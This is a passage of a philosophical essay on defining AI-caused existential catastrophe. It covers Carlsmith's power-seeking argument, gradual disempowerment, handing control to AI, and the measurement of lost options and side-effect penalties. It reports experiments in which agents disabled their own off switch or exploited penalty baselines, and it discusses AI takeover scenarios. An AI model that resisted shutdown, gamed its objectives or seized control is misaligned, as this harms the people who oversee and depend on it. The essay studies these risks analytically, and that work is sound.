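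Dung conceded that the notion could have been clearer and replied that it fits oppression or extinction, not a world where AI keeps people comfortable. This answers the charge of ambiguity but makes the conclusion harder to establish, because Dung now has to show that AI systems would both take control and treat people badly afterwards. But the phrase about determining one's own future still applies to people whom a kind AI system looks after.

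Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, handles this better by making the step from disempowerment to catastrophe a separate premise. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
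| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five figures give the probability of disempowerment:

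0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

Multiplying by 0.95 gives 5.1% for existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) Someone who accepts the first five figures but gives the last premise only 20% gets about 1%. Because each premise has its own probability, readers can see that this person disagrees only about the last one, which they couldn't tell from a single estimate of "AI catastrophe."

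Carlsmith admits he has not thought much about the 95%. One reason to doubt it is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals, perhaps because those goals are right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Another reason is that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, which raises the dispute about successors again. The 95% therefore depends on a factual question, what AI systems would do with the future, and a moral one, how good that future would be, so two people could give the same figure for different reasons.

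Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI replaced people in all these roles, every government and company might have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce one another, as companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture.

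They distinguish two stages of this process. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Getting from the first stage to existential catastrophe through the second requires only the factual premise that relative disempowerment eventually becomes absolute. If it does, and people can no longer feed themselves, few would dispute calling the result a catastrophe. But the premise is uncertain, and it is false in Barnett's comfortable world.

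Kulveit and colleagues also say that relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life didn't fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. This assumes that control matters apart from how well people live, a moral premise that anyone who judges the future only by welfare will reject. Kulveit and colleagues seem less sure of it when they discuss culture. They compare humans in an AI-dominated world to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. They call such an outcome for humanity "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly about what it might lead to. The comparison could support a harsher judgment, since many Indigenous people regard their loss of self-government as a catastrophe even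 if their art is thriving.

### Handing over control willingly

Carlsmith's last premise concerns only *unintentional* disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity if people choose it deliberately and with understanding. Outcome B would then be a catastrophe if AI systems forced it on people, but perhaps not if people chose it, even if daily life were the same in both cases.

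Such a condition has to specify whose consent counts. If the staff of one company intentionally hand the world over to their AI system, the transfer is still involuntary for about 8 billion other people. A referendum would be fairer, but a 60% vote in favour would still impose the result on the other 40% and on everyone born later. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, similarly complains that it is hard to see where most of humanity gives its consent in optimistic visions of rule by AI.

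Consent is also hard to identify when control passes to AI gradually. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Each transfer of control is voluntary in a sense, but nobody chooses the combined result.

Suppose, though, that every adult on Earth understood outcome B and voted for it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and held that a free society would allow the sale. A permanent transfer of power to AI raises the same question for all of humanity. Someone who follows Mill could call outcome B a catastrophe despite the unanimous vote, while someone who follows Nozick could object only on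 behalf of people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Mill's objection depends on the arrangement being irreversible, as it is in outcome B.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 this became a public argument among AI companies. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people agreed that this change was inevitable, not that it was good.

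Some people apparently think human disempowerment would be good. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reportedly reasoned that people would have no good grounds, and perhaps no moral right, to keep control once AI had proved better at curing diseases and averting disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future.

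Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. As Amanda Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, which had cited Amodei's earlier remarks in favour of handing "life-critical" decisions to AI. It had also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address the earlier remarks.

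In their public statements, the executives all oppose giving AI the power to govern. It remains unclear where a task ends and government begins. An AI system that assigns hospital beds is completing a task, while one that divides a country's health budget between cancer and dementia is arguably governing, though both may be doing the same kind of calculation. Amodei wants to protect "legitimacy", the same thick concept that makes domination hard to identify.

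Anonymous employees are weak evidence of a reasoned moral disagreement, but the writer Scott Alexander has argued under his own name for handing control to an AI. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". This condition is demanding, and Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that an AI met it. But someone who would hand over control on that condition doesn't regard the loss of human control as catastrophic in itself.

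Others dislike the idea but fear the alternatives more. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes a handover but writes that strong forces will push towards one, and that once superintelligence exists all the known alternatives look worse in one way or another, which he takes as a reason not to build superintelligence. These views make the choice of baseline important, because outcome B is an enormous loss of power compared with the present but much better than extinction.

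### Whose power?

The table applies Bales's three senses and the four descriptive measures to outcomes B and D.

| Test | B: AI systems make every major decision, irreversibly | D: permanent human dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Only if the AI systems' power is illegitimate | Yes, but by humans |
| Incapacitation | Only if self-government is part of a good life | Only if freedom is part of a good life |
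| Disenfranchisement of humanity | Yes | No |
| Humans receive under 1% of income | Unclear | No |
| AI systems make most major decisions | Yes | No, if the dictator makes them |
| AI systems could easily kill everyone | Probably | Unclear |
| People could not take control back | Yes | Yes |

Outcome D doesn't count as disenfranchisement because Bales defines the term for humanity as a whole, and rule by the whims of one human is still human influence. Bales recognises that a group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else, but sets that case aside to focus on takeover by AI. If catastrophe were defined using only his third sense, D would therefore count as a future in which humanity had kept its power, even though all but a few people had lost theirs.

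The same problem affects outcome B, because most people have little power to begin with. If AI systems took control of North Korea and governed it kindly, the Kim family would lose a lot of power, but a farmer there would seem to lose almost none. Bales mentions in passing that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Someone who treated the two losses alike would have to care that humans rule, but not which humans rule or how they treat everyone else.

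Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its army and police, and they can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and joined the protesters, and his government fell within days. A farmer with no vote has a small share in that power, and would lose it for good if machines did the work of soldiers. The farmer's children would lose it too, though they might otherwise have lived to see a freer government. If the new rulers are kind and the old ones were not, how much this loss matters again depends on the value of self-government, which the farmer and a philosopher who has always had a vote might judge differently.

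## Counting lost options

Someone who loses power has fewer options, so the simplest way to measure the loss might be to count the options lost. A participant in a 2015 forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper credited Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, with defining an existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available to you. The participant thought this definition was "kind of doomed". They suspected that an objective count would become a count of physical possibilities, such as the number of ways people could arrange the particles they have, and nobody cares about that number.

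The proposal is still attractive because people who want different things all want options. A monk, a banker and a revolutionary disagree about how to live, but each would lose something if a regime imprisoned them. John Rawls used a similar idea in his list of "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. Toby Ord sometimes describes lost potential as a loss of options too. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that a ruined civilisation whose survivors could only ever forage would have "very meager options".

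One way to compare options requires no counting or moral judgement. If an event removes some of people's options and adds none, they have lost options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this ranking "set inclusion" and notes that it leaves most pairs of situations unranked. Almost every large event adds some options and removes others. In outcome B, where AI systems make every major decision, people can no longer govern themselves, but they may be able to live to 120. Determining whether they have more or fewer options overall requires counting them.

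### A theorem about counting

Two economists found that a few plausible assumptions make counting unavoidable. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus of options by the freedom they offer. They made three assumptions, or axioms:

1. *No choice.* A menu with only one option offers no freedom of choice, so all such menus are equal.
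2. *More is better.* A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together with the requirement that the ranking be consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), these axioms leave only one possible ranking. Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B exactly when

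|A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A. Nothing else about the options matters.

A traveller's choices illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, a menu with only a train equals a menu with only a blue car. By the third axiom, adding a red car to both keeps them equal, so "train or red car" equals "blue car or red car". Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size are equal. By the second axiom, "train or bus" beats "train", and by the third, adding a bicycle to both gives a menu of three options that beats a menu of two. Since all menus of the same size are equal, any three options beat any two.

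Pattanaik and Xu called this rule "naive". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their result as a kind of impossibility theorem. A train and a car offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour, so at least one of the axioms must be wrong, and they suspected the third.

The rule's result also depends on how people describe the options. Suppose a town has a train and a bus service, which makes two options. If half the buses are red and half are blue, and passengers can choose between them, we could also count three options, though nobody can go anywhere new. A second town has no train, but its buses come in red, blue, green and yellow. By the counting rule, its four options offer more freedom than the first town's three. A definition that called the loss of half of all options a catastrophe would have the same weakness, because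 anyone could move an event above or below the threshold by describing the options more or less finely.

An obvious fix is to give more weight to options that differ more from each other. Van Hees tried several ways of measuring how much a new option differs from those already available, and found that each led to contradictions when combined with plausible axioms. A simpler method, which compares only the two most different options, has the drawback of implying that people who may express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between.

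Judging how much options differ also depends partly on what we value. A poet's job seems very different from a baseball pitcher's, while a pitcher's and a shortstop's seem much alike. Someone who sorted jobs by their first letter would instead group the poet with the pitcher. We sort jobs by what they involve because that is what matters to the people who do them.

### Weighing options by their worth

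Sen rejected the first axiom instead. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office, and compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. Each menu contains one option, so the axiom ranks them equally. Sen thought it absurd to say that both gave him the same effective freedom, since he would much rather walk. Sen (1987) had already argued more generally in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture given three years before the theorem, that an overall measure of what people are able to do must give weights to different abilities, and that choosing the weights is "inescapably evaluational".

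This raises the question of whose preferences should set the weights. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had suggested in 1982 that an option adds to freedom only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. As Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2004) explain, this rule conflicts with the no-choice axiom whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another. Suppose they all prefer walking to hopping:

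- Adding "walk" to a menu with only "hop" increases freedom, so {hop, walk} beats {hop}.
- Neither {hop} nor {walk} offers a choice, so they are equal.
- Adding "hop" to a menu with only "walk" adds nothing, so {hop, walk} equals {walk}.

The first two lines imply that {hop, walk} beats {walk}, which contradicts the third. Gustafsson uses a related theorem in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* to argue that freedom of choice has no value in itself. Sen's solution, denying that {hop} and {walk} are equal, seems more natural. But a definition of catastrophe based on Sen's approach would have to specify which options are worth more, and one based on Jones and Sugden's would have to specify who is reasonable.

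Foster describes a method that avoids choosing one set of preferences. It lists all the preferences a person might turn out to have, and ranks one menu above another only if it is at least as good for every one of them. If the list is short, the method can compare many menus, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. Including every possible preference removes that decision, but the method then becomes set inclusion again and can compare very few menus. A definition could also leave the preferences blank for each person to fill in, but people who filled them in differently would disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

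The philosopher Ian Carter gives the best defence of counting in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He distinguishes the value of being free to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion, from the value of being free as such. One reason to care about freedom as such is that people make mistakes about what is valuable. A committee that listed the most worthwhile human activities in 1700 would have left out many that people now value. This argument is especially strong for permanent losses, because people can't recover the option if they later learn that it was valuable.

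Carter measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make to the world. This partly solves the problem of the coloured buses. A shopper who can choose among 21 brands of washing powder doesn't have three times the freedom of a shopper with seven, because each new brand allows little that the first one didn't. Robert Sugden objects that a biologist or an artist would measure change differently, and asks why the physical measure should take priority over theirs. According to Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Carter replies that Sugden confuses value-neutrality with value-independence. Carter claims only that his measure is value-neutral, which means that it doesn't favour one way of life over another. A value-independent measure would be one that people could justify without relying on any values.

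Carter's measure therefore passes the wording question, but the reason for choosing it is a liberal view about why freedom matters, which someone who thinks only good options are worth having will reject. Garnett defends a weaker position, that the number of options should be one of three components in a measure of freedom, along with their variety and their particular worth. His example of why number alone isn't enough is a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers couples dozens of fonts for the licence. He thinks only philosophical argument can settle how much weight each component should get.

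Charles Taylor made a similar point about dictatorship in 1979. Communist Albania banned religion, but its capital probably had fewer traffic lights per head than London. Traffic lights stop Londoners many times a day, whereas a ban on worship might prevent only a few acts a week, and only for believers. Anyone who counts the acts each state prevents could conclude that Albania was the freer country. A defender of counting can answer that a state needs informers, prisons and closed borders to enforce such a ban, and that these prevent a vast number of other acts. That is a good answer for Albania, but it might not work for outcome D, because a dictator with good AI surveillance could leave people alone almost always and stop only the few acts that threatened the regime.

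### Smallpox and nerve gas

A definition that counted only the options nobody can get back would still require judgement about which losses matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that every decision is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends Tuesday morning playing tennis can never spend that morning doing anything else. People who call the loss of a species irreversible, but don't say the same of a tennis match, have already judged that the species matters more. Sunstein adds that precautions can be irreversible too, since money that a government has sunk into preventing one danger is no longer available for another.

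Greaves points out that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible, so hardly any disaster removes an option on the strictest reading of "irreversible". The loosest reading has the opposite problem, because something is lost every minute. Someone has to choose a point between the two to get a useful definition.

Some permanent losses of options are great achievements. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Nobody can now catch smallpox from a neighbour, and doctors can't study how it spreads naturally. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy these last stocks, partly because that would remove the option of doing research on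 them.

A defender of counting can reply that everyone who would have died of smallpox has gained a lifetime of options, far more than eradication removed. Similarly, the ban on chemical weapons forbids generals to use nerve gas, but everyone they might have killed can go on making choices. A fair count therefore probably gives the right verdict in both cases.

Counting lost options gives the wrong result for weapons that nobody would have used. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. If no army ever would have, the ban saved nobody's sight, and its only effect on the count was to remove an option from every government that signed it. Hardly anyone would call this even a small loss. Carter could say that a government is less free when it can't blind people and that this freedom was outweighed, but most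 people would say that the option to blind soldiers was never worth anything.

Losing an option can be useful. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain an advantage by giving up the ability to back down. Similarly, each government that signs a treaty accepts a limit so that the others will too. An AI system that enforced such treaties would remove many options from every government, but it might also make them safer.

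### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers have faced a practical version of the same problem. An AI system told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way because nobody mentioned the vase. Listing everything it shouldn't break is impractical, so researchers looked for a general measure of how much an action changes the world. They could then reduce the system's reward when the change was large. Three such measures are close to a count of options, and each could in principle serve as a definition of catastrophe.

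Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a penalty based on the situations, or "states", that the AI system can still bring about:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

Here N is the number of possible states, and Σ means adding up the results for every state *s*. R(x, s) measures how easily the system can get from x to *s*, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it certainly can. The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. "Max" means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach adds 0.

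Suppose a room contains three vases, each of which can be intact or broken. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If all the vases are intact, the system can reach all eight, since it can break any vase it likes. If it breaks one, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is

(8 − 4) / 8 = 0.5.

If the robot breaks all three vases, only one of the eight states remains reachable, and the penalty is 7/8. An older penalty, which depends only on whether the system can return to the baseline, would be 1 whether the robot broke one vase or all three, so a robot that had broken one would have no incentive to spare the other two.

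R can also be a probability, which helps with outcomes that are very unlikely but not impossible. In Greaves's dictatorship, with its 1% chance of escape, R for a free future falls to about 0.01, so the formula gives a large loss even though freedom is still possible.

The problem with the coloured buses also arises here. Suppose we describe the first vase in more detail, as intact, broken into large pieces or broken into small pieces, and neither kind of broken vase can be turned into the other. There are now 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Breaking the first vase into large pieces leaves four of them, a penalty of 8/12, or about 0.67. Breaking the second vase leaves six, a penalty of 0.5. The penalty for breaking the first vase is larger only because we described its fragments in more detail.

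In tests of simple AI agents in small grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents whose baseline was the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because nobody had eaten it in that state. In another, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. When its baseline was a world in which it had done nothing, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing only at that moment worked best. Even this baseline fails for a self-driving car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled the passenger's coffee anyway, so the car faces no penalty for spilling it.

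The formula contains no moral terms, but the researchers needed values to choose it. They scored each version against a separate measure of what the designer really wanted, and rejected versions that produced "undesirable" behaviour. They also acknowledge that people usually care far more about some states than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. Sen had already concluded that human abilities need to be weighted too.

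### Goals and bits

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related penalty in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. It is based on goals instead of states:

d = (1/M) × Σ |V(baseline, g) − V(now, g)|.

M is the number of goals on a list, and V(x, g) is the highest score the AI system could achieve on goal *g* if it started from x. Suppose there are three goals, and the system could score 10 on each before it acts and 10, 4 and 16 afterwards. The penalty is

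(0 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. This is useful because an AI system that suddenly becomes able to achieve almost any goal may be dangerous. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, both penalties let agents disable their own off switch when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains. But a system that learned how to cure a disease would also be penalized, because it would gain the ability to do many things. A definition of catastrophe would presumably count only losses, which would make the figure 2.

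The goals on the list need not be good ones. Turner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent most side effects in SafeLife, a game in which agents can destroy patterns of living cells. This is some of the best evidence that a measure that doesn't include human values can protect things humans care about. A random goal probably works because many goals depend on the same resources. Still, it offers little protection to something that only humans value, such as an old cemetery.

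The third measure, empowerment, comes from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. They treated the link between actions and results as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and asked how much information an agent could send along it:

E = max I(A; S).

A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows. I(A; S), their "mutual information", is the amount that an observer who saw only the result would learn about the action, measured in bits. "Max" means that the agent mixes its actions in whatever way makes this amount largest. If every action has a reliable result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can choose among eight outcomes has

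log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

and one that can choose between two has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Empowerment improves on a simple count of options because it excludes those that people can't reliably obtain. If a lottery picks one of eight outcomes regardless of what an agent does, the agent's empowerment is zero. But empowerment still depends on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose one agent can choose among eight outcomes (3 bits) and another between two (1 bit). If the description also distinguishes two colours for each of the first agent's outcomes and 16 shades for each of the second's, and the agents can choose among these, the first has 16 outcomes (4 bits) and the second has 32 (5 bits). The second agent now has more empowerment than the first, though neither has gained an option that most people would notice.

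Another limitation, which Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that empowerment depends on how many states an agent can reach but not on which ones. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same. By this measure, a regime that abolished elections and introduced several hundred new television channels could leave its subjects as empowered as before.

### Can a side effect be bad without values?

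Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the 2010s that "bad side effects" is a value-laden category. An AI system that cured cancer would also change a million other things. It would move air molecules, put oncologists out of work and perhaps poison a river. No physical feature separates the effects we mind from the ones we don't. To pick out the bad ones, the system would need to know a great deal about what humans value, and a system that knew that wouldn't need a separate rule about side effects.

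Yudkowsky also discussed the main reply, which is to penalise all large effects, not only bad ones. "Large" might be a much simpler concept than "bad", but a system penalised this way would also avoid large effects that people want, including a cure for cancer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2018 that any measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let an AI system do something useful. Later experiments haven't refuted this, because they involve worlds far simpler than ours. But a measure of impact might still be a valuable safeguard if it prevented most disasters, even if it also prevented some good things.

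Shah and colleagues offered a different reply in 2019. They argued that an AI system can learn what people value by looking at the world, because people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been taking care to walk around it. The designer doesn't have to write down any values, but the measure then depends on the values of whoever arranged the room. In a country that one family has arranged to suit itself for 70 years, an AI system might learn mainly what that family wants.

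The three penalties are also limited as definitions of human catastrophe because they measure what the AI system can do, not what people can do. In 2025 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed measuring human power directly and having AI systems aim to increase its long-term total. Their measure is based on how well people could pursue a wide range of possible goals, so nobody has to decide which goals are good. But to combine many people's power into one number, they had to decide how to treat inequality, and they chose a formula that gives extra weight to people with little power. Many people will find that choice attractive, though a libertarian who cares only about how people acquired their power will disagree with it.

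Another 2025 paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers* by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, shows why the choice can't be avoided. In their simulations, an AI assistant that tried to maximise one person's empowerment often reduced another person's influence over the world they shared. Unlike a measure for a single person, a measure for 8 billion people needs a view about fairness.

### The five test outcomes

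The verdicts depend on whether one treats humanity as a single agent or looks at the options of a typical person.

| Outcome | Humanity as a single agent | A typical living person |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI-designed pathogen kills 30 million | Little lasting change | Little lasting change |
| B: AI systems make every major decision, irreversibly | Large loss | Could go either way |
| C: voluntary extinction with happy AI successors | Total loss, unless the successors count | Little loss until near the end |
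| D: permanent dictatorship with rising living standards | Little or no loss | Could go either way |
| E: 100,000 deaths from bad medical advice | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Outcomes A and E count as very small losses because the survivors keep nearly all their options. The dead lose all of theirs, but the total loss across everyone would be only about 0.4% in A and about 0.001% in E. Defining catastrophe as a large loss of options would therefore exclude A, even though 30 million people die in it.

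In outcome B, humanity can no longer choose its own course, a loss Bales calls disenfranchisement. A typical person might still have more options than anyone alive today, with a longer life, easier travel and more free time. Anyone counting options would have to weigh these private gains against the loss of a public choice that most people exercise only every few years.

In outcome C, people give up options freely, since each couple could have had more children. Their choice leads to a catastrophe if that means having fewer options, but it may not if catastrophe means that something has *deprived* people of options, though the last generation might wish that earlier ones had chosen differently. The conscious successors may have far more options than humans ever did, so whether C is an enormous loss or an enormous gain depends on whether the successors' options count.

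Outcome D is the most awkward for the proposal. If humanity is treated as a single agent, rule by one human hardly counts as a loss, as with disenfranchisement. It may even count as a gain, because one ruler can carry out plans that 8 billion people would never agree on. The subjects have lost the ability to vote, protest and change their government, but as they grow richer they can buy and do thousands of new things. Someone who wants the count to show a loss must decide how many new consumer goods make up for a vote, and the dictator's supporters may choose a different number.

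## A mathematical definition that leaves the values open

Every measure of lost options depends on someone's judgement about which options matter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) leaves that judgement to whoever designs the AI system. Its definition is a formula that takes the designer's preferences as an input, so two people can accept the formula, enter different preferences and disagree about whether the same future is catastrophic.

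The formula comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by pursuing rewards. A *designer* builds an *agent*, an AI system, and decides whether to deploy it in an *environment*, which could be a computer game or the whole world. The environment passes through a series of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how much the designer likes it, and the value of a whole course of events is

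r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the next state, r₂ the reward for the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further on counts for about a third as much.

An agent's *performance* is the expected value of what follows if the designer deploys it. Marklund and colleagues base this expectation on the probabilities of the designer or an outside observer rather than the agent's own beliefs, because those beliefs are part of what they want to evaluate.

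### Two standards that fail

Researchers often compare an agent with the best one possible. An agent that cured half of all cancers would fall short of one that cured them all, but it would have harmed nobody. This comparison alone therefore doesn't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one.

Other researchers also use the worst case, which is what a powerful agent would achieve if it wanted the opposite of what the designer wants. Most people who fear AI instead expect it to do damage while pursuing a goal of its own. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals. The result is a catastrophe for the animals, but much better than deliberate torture.

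A definition based on the worst possible outcome can also count a mild outcome as catastrophic. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call an agent's goals catastrophic if pursuing them with ever greater power would drive human value down to its lowest possible level. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. If engineers made the crash impossible, the worst remaining result would be a delay worth 0.4, and an agent that aimed for the delay would have catastrophic goals under this definition. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, using a cut-off above the worst case, but they don't tie the cut-off to any reference point.

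### How much an agent undoes

Marklund and colleagues use two reference values. The *baseline value* is what the designer can expect without deploying the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it, so the definition needs a second value to show how large the harm is.

The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a random course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences, meaning that someone who saw the events would learn nothing about those preferences. For example, a visitor to a city could guess from its parks and hospitals that its builders liked greenery and feared disease, but a heap of randomly mixed atoms would give no such clues. Of the random courses of events that are independent in this sense, the definition uses the one with the shortest description as a computer program.

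Performance V is "η-catastrophic", for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

Suppose the baseline value is 100, the orthogonal value is 10 and the agent's performance is 28. The agent has then undone

(100 − 28) / (100 − 10) = 72 / 90 = 80%

of the difference, so its performance is 0.8-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues interpret the difference mainly as the benefit of human activity. People have spent thousands of years draining swamps, building hospitals and writing laws to suit themselves, and an agent that rearranges the world for some other purpose undoes that work. The difference also includes benefits that nobody built, such as air with enough oxygen to breathe.

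The formula has the same structure as Greaves's, with orthogonal value in place of painless extinction. It also doesn't set a threshold, so a catastrophe could begin at 50% or at 80%. The scale is very long whatever the threshold. If a designer values all lives equally and thinks losing everyone would be as bad as the orthogonal course of events, outcomes A and E barely register on it, just as they do in a count of lost options.

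Earlier in 2026, the same three researchers used a different second reference point in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. It was the value the designer could expect if a highly capable agent pursued a goal unrelated to the designer's. They now consider this approach problematic because it works only if such an agent would do great damage. Many people who worry about AI believe it would, but others don't, and a definition shouldn't assume the answer.

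### A grid and a city of blocks

The paper's mathematical example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The designer most wants the world to be on one square and most wants to avoid another. Staying on the best square forever would be worth about 10, and staying on the worst about −10. Past human activity has probably brought the world fairly near the best square, and without the agent people would keep moving it closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about

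4.1 (where the world already is) + 3.7 (expected improvement) = 7.8.

The orthogonal value is 0, because a course of events unrelated to the designer's wishes is as likely to pass near the bad square as near the good one. Performance is therefore 0.8-catastrophic at 1.56 or below. Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would consider a marker's movement around a grid catastrophic, so they add an example from the block-building computer game Minecraft.

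Their Minecraft world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block or other content. A human player has spent a long time building a city and may now deploy an AI agent to help. A program that fills every cell at random needs only 12 symbols in Python, by the researchers' count. Nobody could describe a city with beautiful parks in 12 symbols, so the simplest course of events almost certainly contains no such city. For the same reason, it won't contain the city this designer would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value therefore lies far below the baseline and far above the worst case.

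This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the designer's ideal city. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological, but leave open why simple things in ordinary languages should be bad.

They also say that the definition is meaningful only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and they call the exceptions contrived. But a designer who shared David Benatar's view of existence could easily be an exception. The formula would then count some improvements as catastrophes, as Greaves's definition does when extinction is better than survival.

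### A doctor, a campaigner and a dictator

Outcome B, in which people live long and well but AI systems make every major decision, shows how much an outcome's value depends on the designer. The table gives invented values for three designers, all with a baseline value of 100 and an orthogonal value of 10.

| Designer | What the agent brings about | Performance | Share of the difference undone |
|---|---|---|---|
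| A doctor who cares most about health | Outcome B | 140 | None |
| A campaigner who cares most about self-government | Outcome B | 19 | 90% |
| The dictator in outcome D | His subjects' liberation | −8 | 120% |

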